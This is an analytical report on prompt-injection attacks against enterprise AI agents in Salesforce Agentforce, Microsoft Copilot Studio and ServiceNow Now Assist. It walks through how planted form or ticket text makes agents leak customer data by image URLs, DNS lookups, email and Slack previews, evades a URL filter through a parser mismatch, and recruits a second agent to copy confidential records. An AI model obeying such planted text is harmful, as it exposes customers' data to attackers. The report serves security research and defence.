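ForcedLeak is good evidence that each step could work in a real product. Noma's server received the leads' email addresses, so the result doesn't depend on guesses about what an agent might do. A Salesforce spokesperson also told Martin that the company was aware of "the vulnerability reported by Noma" and had released patches for it.

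There is much less evidence on how often the attack would succeed. Noma's post doesn't give the number of attempts, the success rate, the language model used, the agent's instructions, or how many wordings of the planted text failed before one worked. A language model can respond differently to the same text on different runs, so the post's screenshot of leaked addresses could come from an attack that works nine times in ten or one that works once in fifty. The difference may not matter much to an attacker, who can easily submit the form again, but it matters more to a company trying to estimate its risk from a single planted lead.

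Noma also defined the exposed group broadly, as any organisation that used Agentforce with Web-to-Lead enabled. Neither Noma nor Salesforce, in its public statement, estimated how many there were. The attack also needed an employee who asked an agent about leads and had permission to see other people's. A company that had Web-to-Lead enabled but used Agentforce only to answer customers' questions about deliveries would fit Noma's definition, even though the attack could not have started there. Noma turned on Web-to-Lead for its test, which shows that the combination was possible but not that it was common.

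The amount of data at risk is also uncertain. Noma warned that an attacker could have exposed sales plans, internal communications and years of customer history, and could have altered records, but its test extracted only email addresses. As with GeminiJack, everything stolen in one answer had to fit into an image address. If email addresses averaged 25 characters, a list of 100,000 leads would contain about 2.5 million characters of them, so an attacker would more realistically have obtained part of the list, or used several planted leads to ask for different parts.

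Hackread's *ForcedLeak Flaw in Salesforce Agentforce AI Agent Exposed CRM Data* reports that ForcedLeak's severity score rose from 9.1 to 9.4, but the score doesn't settle any of these questions. Scores for the same flaw can also differ widely. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), Microsoft gave EchoLeak 9.3, while the US National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. A better measure of a customer's exposure in summer 2025 would have been how many of its employees asked Agentforce about leads from a public form, and what else those employees had permission to see.

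## Two later attacks on Agentforce through lead forms

Salesforce's repairs of September 2025 addressed how ForcedLeak got data out of Agentforce. They didn't change the public lead form or stop the agent from acting on what strangers typed into it. In 2026 two security firms attacked through the same form again. Capsule Security's attack, which it named PipeLeak, made the agent send data out by email. Zenity Labs found web addresses that Salesforce's new filter didn't recognise, and also attacked through Slack, the workplace chat program that Salesforce owns. Zenity named the set of flaws it found SalesBleed.

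### PipeLeak: data sent by email

Capsule published PipeLeak in April 2026, when it launched publicly with $7 million in funding, according to Help Net Security's *Capsule Security debuts with $7 million funding to secure AI agent behavior* (2026). A similar attack on Microsoft's Copilot Studio came out at the same time.

The attacker types instructions into a company's public lead form. An employee later asks the agent to review or process the lead, and the agent carries out the instructions as if they were part of the job. In Capsule's demonstration, the agent called the GetLeadsInformation tool to retrieve customer data, then emailed the data outside the company.

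This route avoided the Trusted URLs filter because it needed no web address. The agent used a tool call to send the stolen data in the text of an email. PromptArmor points out that removing web addresses covers only some of the risk, and that tool calls need other defences, such as human approval. Noma's test of ForcedLeak had stopped at a draft email, whereas in PipeLeak the agent sent the email.

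An email can also hold more data than an image URL. If outgoing messages have the same 32,000-character limit as stored ones and each lead's email address takes about 25 characters, one message could hold roughly 1,200 addresses. Capsule showed the agent collecting and sending multiple leads in bulk, but not emptying a whole customer database, which would also require tools that could read accounts, cases and other records.

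Email carries one extra risk for the attacker because companies usually keep copies or logs of outgoing messages. Investigators could later search these for the recipient and see what the agent sent. An image request leaves much less in the company's records.

### What confirmation of emails can prevent

Salesforce replied that it had fixed the specific scenario Capsule described and had made human confirmation the default for email actions. The new default is more useful than the fix because it applies regardless of how the attacker words the planted text or which records the agent has read.

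The value of the confirmation step depends on what the employee notices before approving the email. Suppose a salesperson asks the agent to answer a lead's questions. She expects to email that lead, and the attacker can put their own address in the form's email field, so the recipient in the confirmation box will look correct. Only the body of the message would show that the agent was about to send a stranger a list of other customers, and a busy salesperson may not read that far.

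Requiring confirmation also works poorly for agents that start automatically when a lead arrives. No employee is waiting to approve the reply, and the company may have wanted the agent because it replies immediately. Such a company has a motive to turn confirmation off, which would reopen the attack route for the agents that outsiders can trigger most easily.

### SalesBleed: the filter and the browser disagreed

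SalesBleed, which Zenity published on 24 September 2026, also began with a planted lead. An employee had to ask Agentforce to process the lead but didn't have to click anything in the answer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Vulnerabilities in Salesforce Agentforce Expose Wider AI Agent Risk* nevertheless describes the attack as needing no interaction from the victim.

The agent used a subagent called General CRM, which had a tool for querying records. According to *Salesforce Agentforceの「SalesBleed」脆弱性* (三村, 2026), this subagent could read accounts (Salesforce's records of customer companies) as well as leads in Zenity's test environment. The planted text contained a request for company names and deal sizes, which a competitor would probably value more than the email addresses that Noma took. Zenity added that the request could have covered anything the tool could reach, which in a "typical" deployment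 included contacts too. The reports don't include a count of customers to support Zenity's description of a typical deployment.

The agent put the data into the address of an image and included the image in its answer. The filter should have removed that address because its domain was not on the list. It failed because two programs read the same text by different rules, which is called a parser mismatch.

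The filter processes the answer first, and the browser then renders what remains and loads any images. If the filter classifies a string as ordinary text, the string stays in the answer, and the browser may still treat it as a URL.

Antipov (2026), in *Один вредоносный лид против всей CRM*, reports that the filter mishandled certain top-level domains (endings such as ".com") and certain sequences of special characters. Both mistakes are easy to make. More than a thousand top-level domains exist, so a filter that looks for familiar endings will miss some valid addresses. Browsers also accept oddly written addresses, such as those with backslashes in place of forward slashes or a line break in the middle. Zenity may have used different characters, but a filter has to handle all of these variations.

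PromptArmor says the filter removes addresses from HTML and CSS, which define a page's content and appearance, and from simpler chat formatting, but it removes only the addresses it recognises. SalesBleed used an ordinary HTML image tag, so the weakness was in recognising the address inside it. EchoLeak had exploited a similar gap in Microsoft's filter.

Correcting the filter for the endings and characters that Zenity reported removes the known gaps, but there may be others. A safer design would use the browser's parser to find the addresses, so that the filter and the browser would always find the same ones. A simpler design would show no images from outside sources in an agent's answer. Users would lose little, because most questions about customers and deals don't need pictures.

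### How a DNS lookup alone can leak data

Infosecurity Magazine reports that the attack used DNS-based exfiltration. The Domain Name System (DNS) translates a name such as example.com into the numerical address of a server. A browser needs that address before it can request an image, so it queries a resolver, a server usually run by the user's employer or internet provider. If the resolver doesn't have the address stored, it queries the name server responsible for the domain.

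A domain's owner chooses its name server, so an attacker can buy a domain, run its name server and record every name looked up under it.

To steal data this way, the attacker plants text that instructs the agent to put the data in the domain name. For a customer called Acme with a $250,000 deal, the image's address might begin with "acme-250000", followed by the attacker's domain. Because no one has looked up that exact name before, the resolver has to send a query containing the customer's name and the deal size to the attacker's name server.

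At this point the lookup has already given the attacker the data. This is true even if the name server replies that no such name exists, so the browser never requests the image, or if a firewall blocks the connection to the attacker's web server.

A DNS lookup can carry little data because a full domain name is limited to 253 characters, and each part between dots to 63. If the attacker's domain takes up 20 characters and each customer record takes 30, one lookup can carry about seven records. The attacker could get more by planting instructions for the agent to include several images, each with a different domain name. This would be a slow way to copy a large database, but it is enough for a list of the biggest deals.

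A DNS leak might also explain why the page's Content Security Policy (CSP) didn't prevent the theft. Willison notes that Salesforce had corrected the CSP after ForcedLeak, so browsers should have blocked images from unlisted domains. But browsers sometimes look up domain names in advance, and a CSP doesn't reliably control those lookups. Antipov instead describes an ordinary image request reaching the attacker's server. If that happened, the CSP must have allowed the request or not applied to that page, and the news reports don't explain which.

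According to Antipov, Agentforce could display a notice saying that security policies had blocked the content, even though the data had already left. An employee who saw the notice would have little reason to report a theft, and a security team that counted such notices would record the attack as blocked. Antipov compares this with a flaw in Kiro, another AI product, where data could leave before the user pressed the button to allow it.

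### Two attacks through Slack

When someone posts a link in Slack, the program fetches the page to show a preview. In SalesBleed, the planted text made the agent produce a link whose address contained customer data. Slack contacted the attacker's server as soon as the link appeared in a message, and the request delivered the data, again without anyone having to click.

Slack's servers fetch these previews, so the request doesn't pass through the employee's browser or the employer's firewall. A correct CSP on Salesforce's pages would not block it.

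Security researchers had known about this kind of leak for two years. In *The dangers of AI agents unfurling hyperlinks*, Willison (2024) relayed a warning from the researcher Johann Rehberger, who noted that an app posting to Slack can turn off previews for its own messages. Developers have a clear reason to do this for an agent that reads strangers' text and posts links. Employees would lose a small picture and a title but could still open the link.

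The other Slack attack misled employees instead of stealing data directly. Agentforce's standard Slack Knowledge functions included an action named "Reply to a Slack Thread". Antipov explains that the agent could use this action to post in a work discussion without confirmation, and that the post did not clearly show which employee's request had triggered it. An outsider could therefore use a lead form to make the company's own agent post a phishing message, such as a link to a fake login page.

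Employees learn to distrust emails from unknown senders, but a reply from the company's agent in an internal discussion looks much safer. The message was also harder to investigate because it didn't name the employee who had used the agent. A suspicious colleague couldn't easily ask that employee about it, and the employee might not know that the agent had posted anything.

These attacks show that a filter's protection depends on where it runs. PromptArmor's account of address removal covers Agentforce's chat inside the Salesforce web app. When the same agent writes in Slack, Slack displays the text and applies its own rules for links and previews. Salesforce therefore has to protect each place separately, even against the same planted lead.

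### How long the SalesBleed repairs took

Zenity reported the flaws to Salesforce on 1 June 2026, and Salesforce acknowledged the report the next day. By 19 August, Zenity had confirmed that the filter now caught the addresses it had missed. A day later it confirmed that Slack posts now identified the person behind them. The last fix, which made confirmation the default for risky Slack actions, was in place by 21 September. Zenity published its findings three days later and said that the attacks it described no longer worked, according to 三村.

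Infosecurity Magazine dates the filter's repair to 18 August, while Antipov and 三村 give 19 August, the day the repair was confirmed. Both dates may be right, because Salesforce may have finished the repair a day before it was confirmed. The magazine also implies that this repair resolved all the issues, but Agentforce could still post in Slack without confirmation for another month.

Salesforce took 79 days to repair the filter and 112 to complete the full set of changes. After Noma's report, it had taken 42 days to start applying Trusted URLs to agents' answers. The comparison is rough, because SalesBleed affected two products and required several changes. During the SalesBleed repairs, a company that had followed Salesforce's advice on trusted addresses was still exposed, and its administrators had no public warning that the filter could fail.

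Antipov also notes that every new request about the same lead gives the planted text another chance to work. If each attempt independently had a 10% chance of success, the attack would have a 52% chance of succeeding at least once in seven requests. A low success rate would therefore offer limited protection to a sales team that repeatedly asks about the same lead.

### What each attack kept and what it replaced

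| Step | ForcedLeak, 2025 | PipeLeak, April 2026 | SalesBleed, September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planting the text | Public lead form | Public lead form | Public lead form |
| Starting the agent | Employee asks about the lead | Employee asks about the lead | Employee asks about the lead |
| Finding data | Other leads | Other leads, in bulk | Leads and accounts |
| Getting data out | Image from a lapsed domain on Salesforce's list | Email | Image address that the filter missed, or a Slack link preview |
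| Other harm shown | None | None | Phishing posts in Slack |
| Salesforce's main repair | Regained the domain and filtered addresses in answers | Made confirmation the default for emails | Corrected the filter, identified who was behind Slack posts and made confirmation the default for risky Slack actions |

The two later attacks reused the lead form and the employee's routine request, and again relied on the agent treating a lead's text as instructions. They differed from the earlier attack mainly in how the data left. PipeLeak sent it by email instead of through an image. SalesBleed used images again and bypassed the filter that Salesforce had added to stop them. If Salesforce's only fix in 2025 had been to regain the lapsed domain, Zenity would not have had to bypass a filter, but it would still have had to deal with the CSP.

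Salesforce also introduced confirmation requirements in stages, first for certain changes to customers' records, then by default for emails, and by September 2026 for risky actions in Slack. Sending a customer list to a stranger and posting under the company's name are both hard to undo, so there was reason to require confirmation for them before anyone demonstrated an attack. A vendor could instead require confirmation for every action that sends something to other people, and make exceptions where customers show that they need them.

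### Whether the repairs raise the attacker's cost

ForcedLeak required a $5 domain and a server to receive the data, while PipeLeak required only an email address. Salesforce's 2025 fixes made it harder to steal data through images, but attackers could use email instead, which cost less. Judged by the cost of an attack, Salesforce's customers were no better protected against this kind of theft when Capsule tested email than they had been the previous summer.

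SalesBleed is better evidence that the repairs help. Someone had to study how the filter parsed addresses and find strings that the browser interpreted differently, which takes more skill than copying a line of HTML. Once someone has found such a string, anyone who learns of it can try it against other customers who rely on the same filter. But Salesforce can also correct the filter for all of them at once.

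Now that both known routes are closed, an attacker who wants to steal data needs another gap in the filter, an employee who approves the wrong email, or a tool that doesn't ask for approval. Each is less reliable than the email tool was when Capsule tested it, so closing routes has made theft harder even though researchers found another one.

But new Salesforce features can add ways for data to leave. PromptArmor notes that Salesforce sells many other AI features and offers MCP servers, which let outside AI software use Salesforce's data and tools. Lead forms also feed a newer feature. According to Slack's instructions, Slack CRM customers can have each form submission posted automatically to a Slack channel, and staff can then ask Slackbot, Slack's assistant, to research the lead. This brings strangers' text to another assistant, which needs its own protections, though Zenity's findings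 don't show that the newer feature is vulnerable.

reCAPTCHA, a test meant to block automated submissions, is optional in the setup instructions. Even when it is on, it would do little against these attacks, since an attacker can type one planted lead by hand.

Fixes that block data from leaving also don't change what data the agent can access. After all three rounds of fixes, planted text could still make the agent search other customers' records, and Salesforce had to block the results everywhere they might leave. David C's rule limits an agent's rights to those of whoever wrote the text it reads. Under that rule, an attacker who exploited a missed address or a careless approval would get little more than the text they had typed into the form.

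## Attacks on agents built in Microsoft Copilot Studio

Capsule Security, the firm behind PipeLeak, also attacked an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio. It typed instructions into a form, and the agent emailed customer data to an outside address. Microsoft treated this as a flaw in its product and fixed it. Around the same time, Tenable, which sells software for finding security weaknesses, built a travel agent in Copilot Studio and got it to reveal card details and cut the price of a trip to zero. Tenable's test shows more about how much access a builder can give an agent without noticing than about defects in Microsoft's software.

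### ShareLeak: from a form field to an outside mailbox

SharePoint is Microsoft's software for sharing documents and lists within a company. A SharePoint list is a table, and its owner can attach a form that lets other people add entries without opening the table. A company might collect complaints this way and have an agent handle each one.

In the attack that Capsule named ShareLeak, the attacker entered text in an ordinary form field, such as the one for comments. According to VentureBeat's *Microsoft patched a Copilot Studio prompt injection. The data exfiltrated anyway* (2026), Copilot Studio joined this text directly to the agent's instructions without cleaning it first. The text included a fake system message, made to look like the operator's words. Ye and colleagues had found that such imitation works far better than a plainly worded command.

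The agent abandoned its original task, searched the SharePoint lists connected to it, and used its Outlook tool to email what it found to the attacker. The data it could take included names, addresses and phone numbers, according to CSO Online's *Copilot and Agentforce fall to form-based prompt injection tricks* (2026).

Unlike the attacks on Agentforce, which took effect only when an employee asked about a lead, ShareLeak apparently required no action by an employee. VentureBeat's advice addresses agents triggered by form submissions, and the CVE record, MITRE's *Copilot Studio Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), lists no user interaction. An attacker could therefore choose when to attack and, if the first wording failed, soon submit the form again.

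An automatic start also affects whose access the agent uses. Under Microsoft's older guidance on automatic triggers, actions ran with the agent maker's credentials. If Capsule's agent worked that way, the planted text could have made it read any connected list that the maker could open, and the email would have come from the maker's account.

The CVE record also lists the required privileges as none, meaning that the attacker needs no account. That is true of the public form VentureBeat describes. If a list's owner accepts entries only from employees, the attacker would have to be an employee or steal a login.

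### Why a warning did not stop the email

During Capsule's test, Microsoft's safety software flagged the request as suspicious, but the agent sent the data anyway. The news accounts don't explain why the flag had no effect. The software may have been set only to record a warning, or the warning may have come too late. Adversa AI's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Agent Security Risks*, a security vendor's profile of the product, describes the result as detection without blocking.

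Data loss prevention (DLP) software, which is meant to detect sensitive information leaving a company, did not react. The company had given the agent permission to send email, and according to VentureBeat, the system treated the message as authorised because it went through a legitimate Outlook action.

Inspecting each message's contents would be a stricter check, but it works better for some data than others. Software can find card numbers fairly reliably because they have a standard length and a check digit. Names, addresses and phone numbers appear in a large share of ordinary business email, so a rule that blocked them would block much legitimate work.

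As with ForcedLeak, neither news account gives the number of attempts, the success rate or the model that the agent used.

### The repair and its public record

Capsule reported the flaw on 24 November 2025, according to the website Claw Times; VentureBeat says it was discovered that day. Microsoft confirmed the flaw on 5 December and patched it on 15 January 2026, 52 days after the report. It published the CVE record, CVE-2026-21520, a week later. Capsule published its findings on 15 April.

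Customers had nothing to install because Copilot Studio runs on Microsoft's servers. Microsoft issues CVE numbers in such cases for transparency, according to its advisory on a different Copilot flaw.

The January record disclosed little. Microsoft's one-sentence description refers to an attacker viewing sensitive information over a network and mentions neither SharePoint nor prompt injection. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-21520* (2026), a copy of Microsoft's advisory data, credits Capsule with the discovery but gives no more detail about the method. For 83 days after the record appeared, customers could learn that Copilot Studio had had a leak, but not that they should check their old form entries for planted instructions.

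Microsoft classified the flaw as command injection, the category for software that fails to neutralise special characters or markers in its input. The category may fit part of ShareLeak. If the fake system message copied the markers that separate the operator's text from everyone else's, software could find and remove them because they have a fixed form. This wouldn't work on a politely worded request for a customer list, since plain English has no such markers. The record lists an "official fix" without describing it, so outsiders can't tell whether Microsoft removed markers, blocked Capsule's wording or changed how form entries reach the model.

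The CVSS severity score of 7.5 reflects an attack that is easy to carry out over the internet, needs no account or help from a victim, and causes a serious loss of confidentiality. The score assumes no effect on integrity, meaning that the attacker cannot alter data. This seems generous to Microsoft, because an attacker who can make an agent send one email could probably make it send others, such as a phishing message from a real company address. Microsoft separately rated the flaw "critical".

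CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, recorded no exploitation of the flaw when it assessed the record in January 2026, and Microsoft's advisory data also lists it as not exploited. This is weak evidence that nobody used the flaw, because customers did not learn what to look for until April. Some other figures in the record are even less useful. For example, STAR Labs' copy in August 2026 showed a statistical forecast of a 1.4% chance of exploitation within 30 days, although Microsoft had closed the flaw seven months earlier.

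### Whether the patch held

Claw Times claimed under the heading "The Patch That Didn't Hold" that data could still leak after Microsoft's patch. If that were true, customers would have been exposed for months while believing they were safe.

The claim almost certainly comes from a misreading of VentureBeat's headline, which says that Microsoft patched the flaw and the data left anyway. According to the article itself, the data left before the patch, during Capsule's testing, even though the safety software had flagged the request. CSO Online, which saw Capsule's findings before publication, also links the data loss to the ignored warning and reports that Microsoft had dealt with the problem on its side.

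VentureBeat advises customers to search for signs of an attack between 24 November and 15 January, which also suggests that the attack no longer worked after 15 January. The start date makes less sense, because the flaw must have existed before Capsule found it in November. A careful customer would search back to the day its agent went live. The CVE record still listed an official fix after its last update on 1 April, and Security Boulevard's *Microsoft and Salesforce Patch AI Agent Flaws That Could Leak Sensitive Data* (2026) also reports the flaw as fixed.

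Claw Times supports the opposing view only with VentureBeat's sentence about the original test. It also says the patch was four months old, when it was three. None of these accounts describes anyone successfully repeating the attack after 15 January.

The mistake also appears in an AI-generated entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents. According to the entry, data left "despite patches and safety mechanisms" and the flaws were exploited in practice, but the reports describe exploitation only by the researchers themselves.

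Two later flaws in Copilot Studio do not show that the ShareLeak patch failed. Kaspersky (2026) lists CVE-2026-26136, an information leak from March, but does not connect it with ShareLeak. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-80098* (2026) describes the other flaw, a failure to check a cryptographic signature, which is unrelated to prompt injection.

It is harder to say whether a reworded version of ShareLeak would work. In 2025 Zenity emailed a prompt injection to a Copilot Studio agent and received Salesforce customer data in reply. Microsoft issued a fix within two months. In an account published by the Cloud Security Alliance, Zenity said the fix seemed to be mainly a classifier that recognised the hostile text, and doubted that this made agents safe. Capsule's attack later that year took a different route, so it doesn't prove that the classifier failed, but it shows that the fix had not solved the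 general problem. Microsoft's ready-made assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot, has a similar history. In *ReLeak*, Simonovich (2026) reported three new ways to take data from it through planted emails.

### Tenable's travel agent

Tenable published its test on 11 December 2025, while Microsoft was still working on ShareLeak. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (2025) describes how the researchers filled a SharePoint file with invented customers and card details and built an agent to handle travel bookings without human help.

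The agent had three tools. "Create item" recorded a new booking, "get item" fetched a booking so the agent could send the customer a summary, and "update item" changed the dates or the number of guests. The agent could also consult a price list for extras such as a spa day or a private tour. The researchers added written instructions to restrict its behaviour.

They then posed as a customer in the chat. This was direct prompt injection, so the attacker did not need an employee to trigger the attack and could read each answer immediately and adjust the next message.

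The agent refused when the researchers asked which tools it had. They then presented the same request as part of the agent's own instructions, and it listed every tool with a description. The list did no damage by itself, but the attacker learned from it that the agent could fetch and change bookings and what those operations were called.

This was the only step that relied on a recognisable trick. Tenable emphasises that the request for other customers' bookings involved "no tricks, no hacks". A filter for hostile wording would find little to flag in a message asking about three reservations. VentureBeat reports that Capsule also studied attacks spread over several harmless-looking messages, which a monitor can miss if it checks each message separately. Tenable's conversation was simpler, but a monitor would still have had more reason to flag the request for bookings if it had also taken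 into account the earlier attempt to list the tools.

### How "get item" exposed other customers' cards

Copilot Studio's menu offers both "get item" and "get items". Tenable's researchers chose "get item" so that a user could see only one reservation at a time. When they asked for reservations 23 to 25, the agent ran "get item" three times and put all three results, including card details, into one answer.

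On each call, the tool did what its name describes. The model decides how often to call a tool, so limiting the tool did not also limit the agent, contrary to what Tenable had expected. Builders can easily overlook this because the menu lists operations, not how a model might use them.

The main weakness was that a single "get item" call could fetch any booking on the list, whoever had made it, and returned the card details along with the travel dates. Tenable presents the repeated calls as the surprising part, but if the agent had been limited to one call per message, the researchers could still have obtained the three strangers' card details by sending three messages instead of one.

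Web developers have dealt with this mistake for decades. A shop's website might show order 1041 at an address ending in that number. If a customer changes the number to 1042 and the site doesn't check who owns that order, it displays somebody else's purchase. The fix is ordinary code that compares the order's owner with the logged-in account before the site shows anything.

Tenable's agent seems to have relied on the model to check users' identities. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that the attack bypassed identity checks, and the only restrictions Tenable describes, apart from its choice of "get item", are the agent's written instructions. Those instructions are text in the prompt, and other text can override them. The reservation numbers gave no protection either, because they were short and consecutive and the researchers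 could guess them.

### How the price fell to zero

"Update item" had a similar problem with columns. The agent needed to change dates and numbers of guests, but its permission to edit an entry also covered the price stored there. When the researchers told the agent to change the price from $1,000 to $0, it did.

The builder of Tenable's travel booking agent let customers update their bookings, which sounds harmless. That permission also let them change the price, though the builder had not explicitly decided to allow this.

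Tenable recommends limiting updates to particular fields, even if this means splitting the data into separate stores. The agent could then read prices from a list that it cannot change. That might not be enough, because an agent that records new bookings presumably also fills in the price, and an attacker could ask for a price of zero when booking. It would be safer for ordinary code to calculate the price from the dates and the price list, and to ignore any figure from the model.

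Tenable's claim to have obtained a free trip slightly overstates what its test showed. The test set a price to zero in a file of invented bookings. A real company would probably take payment through another system, and staff might notice the zero price. But if that system took its prices from the file, it would charge the customer nothing.

### What the two designs show

| | ShareLeak | Tenable's travel agent |
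|---|---|---|
| Who writes the hostile text | Someone filling in a form | A customer chatting with the agent |
| Type of prompt injection | Indirect | Direct |
| Main weakness | The platform mixed form entries with the agent's instructions | The tools could reach any booking and any column |
| Harm shown | Customer records emailed to an outsider | Card details displayed and a price changed |
| Who could repair it | Microsoft, on its own servers | Mainly the person who built the agent |

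ShareLeak is evidence of a flaw in the platform. Capsule also had to set up an agent, and it chose one with access to customer lists and an email tool, so the test partly reflected its choices. But Microsoft designed how Copilot Studio combined a form entry with the agent's instructions. Microsoft could change this without asking any customer to alter an agent, which is a good sign that the defect was in its part of the system.

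Tenable's test shows what Copilot Studio lets customers build. Its post mentions no CVE or fix from Microsoft, and a simple fix is hard to see. If Microsoft stopped "update item" from changing prices, the tool would break for every company whose staff use an agent to maintain a price list. Petri attributes the weakness to broad permissions and the agent's interpretation of natural language, not to the platform's code.

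Tenable's researchers misled one agent that they had built themselves. They did not get past any barrier between customers or reach another company's data. Ynetnews' *Free flights, leaking credit card data* nevertheless called the finding a critical vulnerability in the Copilot Studio platform. Tenable's press release, which KBI.Media published as *Tenable Research Finds No-Code Agentic AI Can Be Used for Financial Fraud*, called it a jailbreak of Copilot Studio.

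Still, Microsoft's design contributed to the result. Its orchestration software let the model repeat a tool call without limit, and its menu offered a tool that works on whole entries to people who may have wanted to expose only two columns.

### Would a real company build this agent?

The obvious objection to Tenable's test is that the researchers built an insecure agent and then showed that it was insecure, which anyone could also do with a website. They put card details in the same list as travel dates, numbered the bookings consecutively, left the identity check to the model and let the agent edit every column. The card details are the least realistic part, because the payment card industry's security standard requires companies to make stored card numbers unreadable. Keeping them as plain text in a shared list would be a serious problem even without an agent.

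Tenable argues that the no-code interface makes such mistakes more likely, because an employee who builds an agent may never have heard of the order-number problem that web developers learn to avoid. SecurityBrief reports Tenable's concern that employees' agents will run without clear guardrails or a security review. The "get item" example supports this argument. Security professionals chose that tool as a precaution because it sounded narrower, and they say it did more than they expected, so a travel company's booking manager would be unlikely to choose more safely.

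Zenity's earlier test answers part of the objection in a different way, by copying a real agent built by the consultancy McKinsey. Mitchell (2025), in *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, identifies that agent as one of Microsoft's own published examples. It dealt with customers autonomously and searched internal data to answer them. Office 365 for IT Pros' *Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection* (2025) considers security firms' reports prone to hype but still finds this one sobering.

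In the McKinsey example, Microsoft was showing companies how to give agents access to customer data and let them answer strangers without supervision, so it is credible that companies do this. Tenable's design also stores card numbers in plain text and lets customers edit prices, which the example doesn't make credible and which depends on a careless builder. Copilot Studio probably has some careless builders, given how many people can use it, but Tenable did not examine any real company's agents and so cannot say how many.

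The objection is also weaker for some parts of the test. Even a company that stored no card numbers would have a problem if its agent showed one customer another's name, address and travel dates. That leak requires only a shared list, guessable booking numbers and a builder who trusts the agent's instructions to keep customers' records separate. These conditions are much easier to imagine in an ordinary business than a free holiday.

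## ServiceNow Now Assist: one agent recruiting another

In ServiceNow's Now Assist, an agent with modest tools can do serious harm because it can pass work to a more capable one, whereas ShareLeak and Tenable's travel agent each involved a single agent with too much access. Aaron Costello of AppOmni demonstrated this in November 2025 by planting instructions in a support ticket. An agent that was only supposed to categorise the ticket recruited a second agent, which copied a confidential ticket to where the attacker could read it.

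AppOmni calls this second-order prompt injection. In an ordinary indirect injection, the attacker can use only the tools of the agent that reads the planted text, but a second-order injection adds the tools of every agent that the first agent can call.

### How agents find each other

With agent discovery, Now Assist looks for another agent when one can't finish a request alone, so the builder doesn't have to decide in advance which agent does what in a fixed workflow. AppOmni lists three conditions for discovery, all of which hold by default.

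The attack requires a language model that supports discovery. Customers could choose ServiceNow's own model or Microsoft's Azure OpenAI service, and both supported it, so the attack could work with either. AppOmni names ServiceNow's model as the default, while ServiceNow's reference page for AI agents lists Azure OpenAI.

The agents also have to be on the same team. Now Assist groups them automatically when a company deploys them to the same place, such as the standard Virtual Agent chatbot. AppOmni says customers often don't realise this has happened.

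Finally, each agent has to be marked as discoverable, which Now Assist does when someone publishes the agent. ServiceNow's *Managing AI agents in Virtual Agent Designer*, from May 2025, describes this setting only as letting an agent start when it matches what a user has said. An administrator who read this would learn that employees could reach the agent, but not that other agents could.

In the background, the AiA ReAct Engine then manages the flow of information between agents and assigns them tasks. When the engine needs an agent for a task, the Orchestrator searches for the most suitable one. It searches only the discoverable agents on the team for the channel where the conversation began, so the agents on that team determine how much a planted instruction can do.

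### The two-ticket attack

Costello used two ready-made ServiceNow agents. The "Categorize ITSM incident" (IT service management) agent reads and summarises a ticket. The "Record Management" agent can read, create and update support tickets and other records of work to be done. He deployed both to a chat channel that only an administrator could use.

He then created a user who could file tickets but couldn't read other people's. Ticket 1 contained information this user wasn't allowed to see. Posing as the user, Costello filed ticket 2. In its description, he told any agent reading the ticket that it could complete its task only after copying the description of ticket 1 into ticket 2. He added that if the agent couldn't do this itself, it could look for other agents that could.

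The permission to look for other agents mattered because the categorising agent could read tickets but, as AppOmni describes it, could not rewrite them. The attacker didn't have to name the Record Management agent or even know that it existed, because the Orchestrator would find it. The attacker needed the number of ticket 1, but the two tickets had consecutive numbers, so anyone who had filed one could guess the other.

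The attack began when the administrator asked the categorising agent about ticket 2.

| Step | Whose rights apply | Why ServiceNow allows it |
|---|---|---|
| The attacker files ticket 2 | The attacker's | This user may create tickets |
| The categorising agent reads ticket 2 | The administrator's | An administrator may use the agent and read the ticket |
| The Record Management agent reads ticket 1 | The administrator's | An administrator may read the ticket |
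| The Record Management agent copies ticket 1 into ticket 2 | The administrator's | An administrator may edit the ticket |
| The attacker opens ticket 2 | The attacker's | Users may read their own tickets |

The planted text told the agent to return to its original task afterwards, so the administrator could still get the categorisation and would have little reason to suspect anything. The copied text also replaced the description of ticket 2, which had contained the instructions, so anyone who opened the ticket later would no longer see them. If the company kept a change history, it would presumably still contain the old text and would probably show the change under the administrator's name.

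Costello chose an administrator as the victim, which made the attack as powerful as possible. In a real company, service desk staff would probably do most of the categorising. This theft would have worked against any user who could read and edit all tickets.

The earlier attacks, ForcedLeak, PipeLeak and ShareLeak, all had to send data out of the company. In this one, the data stayed inside ServiceNow and moved to a record the attacker could already read, so a filter on web addresses or outgoing email would not have detected it. Because the attacker needs a login, the main suspects would be employees, contractors, and customers with access to a support portal.

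### Why access control lists did not stop it

ServiceNow protects records with access control lists (ACLs), which are rules about who may read or change them. In Costello's test, the ACLs prevented the attacker from opening ticket 1 directly but didn't stop the two agents, which were confused deputies acting with the administrator's rights.

Companies can also put ACLs on the agents themselves. ServiceNow's *Implement access control in AI agents* explains that these control who can start an agent but not what it does afterwards, and notes that this is often misunderstood. An ACL on the categorising agent would not have helped, because the person who started it was an administrator authorised to do so.

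What an agent can do depends on the identity it runs under. By default, it runs as the "dynamic user", the person or process that started it. The builder can instead choose an "AI user", an account with fixed roles. Chen, a ServiceNow employee, wrote that AI Agent Studio, the tool for building agents, added this choice in the Yokohama Patch 6 and Zurich Patch 1 releases.

For agents that run as the dynamic user, the builder can also list approved roles. The agent then gets only the user's roles that are on the list, a restriction called role masking. According to ServiceNow's *ACLs, role masking, and user identities in AI Agent Studio*, when a workflow calls an agent, the agent's list can further narrow the roles that the workflow's list allows but cannot add to them.

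AppOmni doesn't report whether the agents in its test had lists of approved roles, and the result would depend on which roles were listed. ServiceNow's *Record management AI agent*, from August 2026, shows a list with two approved roles, one specific to the agent and one called "itil", the usual role for service desk staff. An agent limited to these roles could probably still copy one ticket into another, because the itil role is for handling tickets, but it could not make somebody an administrator.

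### Role changes, emails and ServiceNow's protection

In other tests, Costello used more complex planted text to get an agent to assign roles to a malicious user, including the administrator role. This is more serious than a leaked ticket because the attacker could then log in and read or change almost anything without using an agent. Costello also got agents to email the contents of records to an outside address, on an installation with outgoing email switched on.

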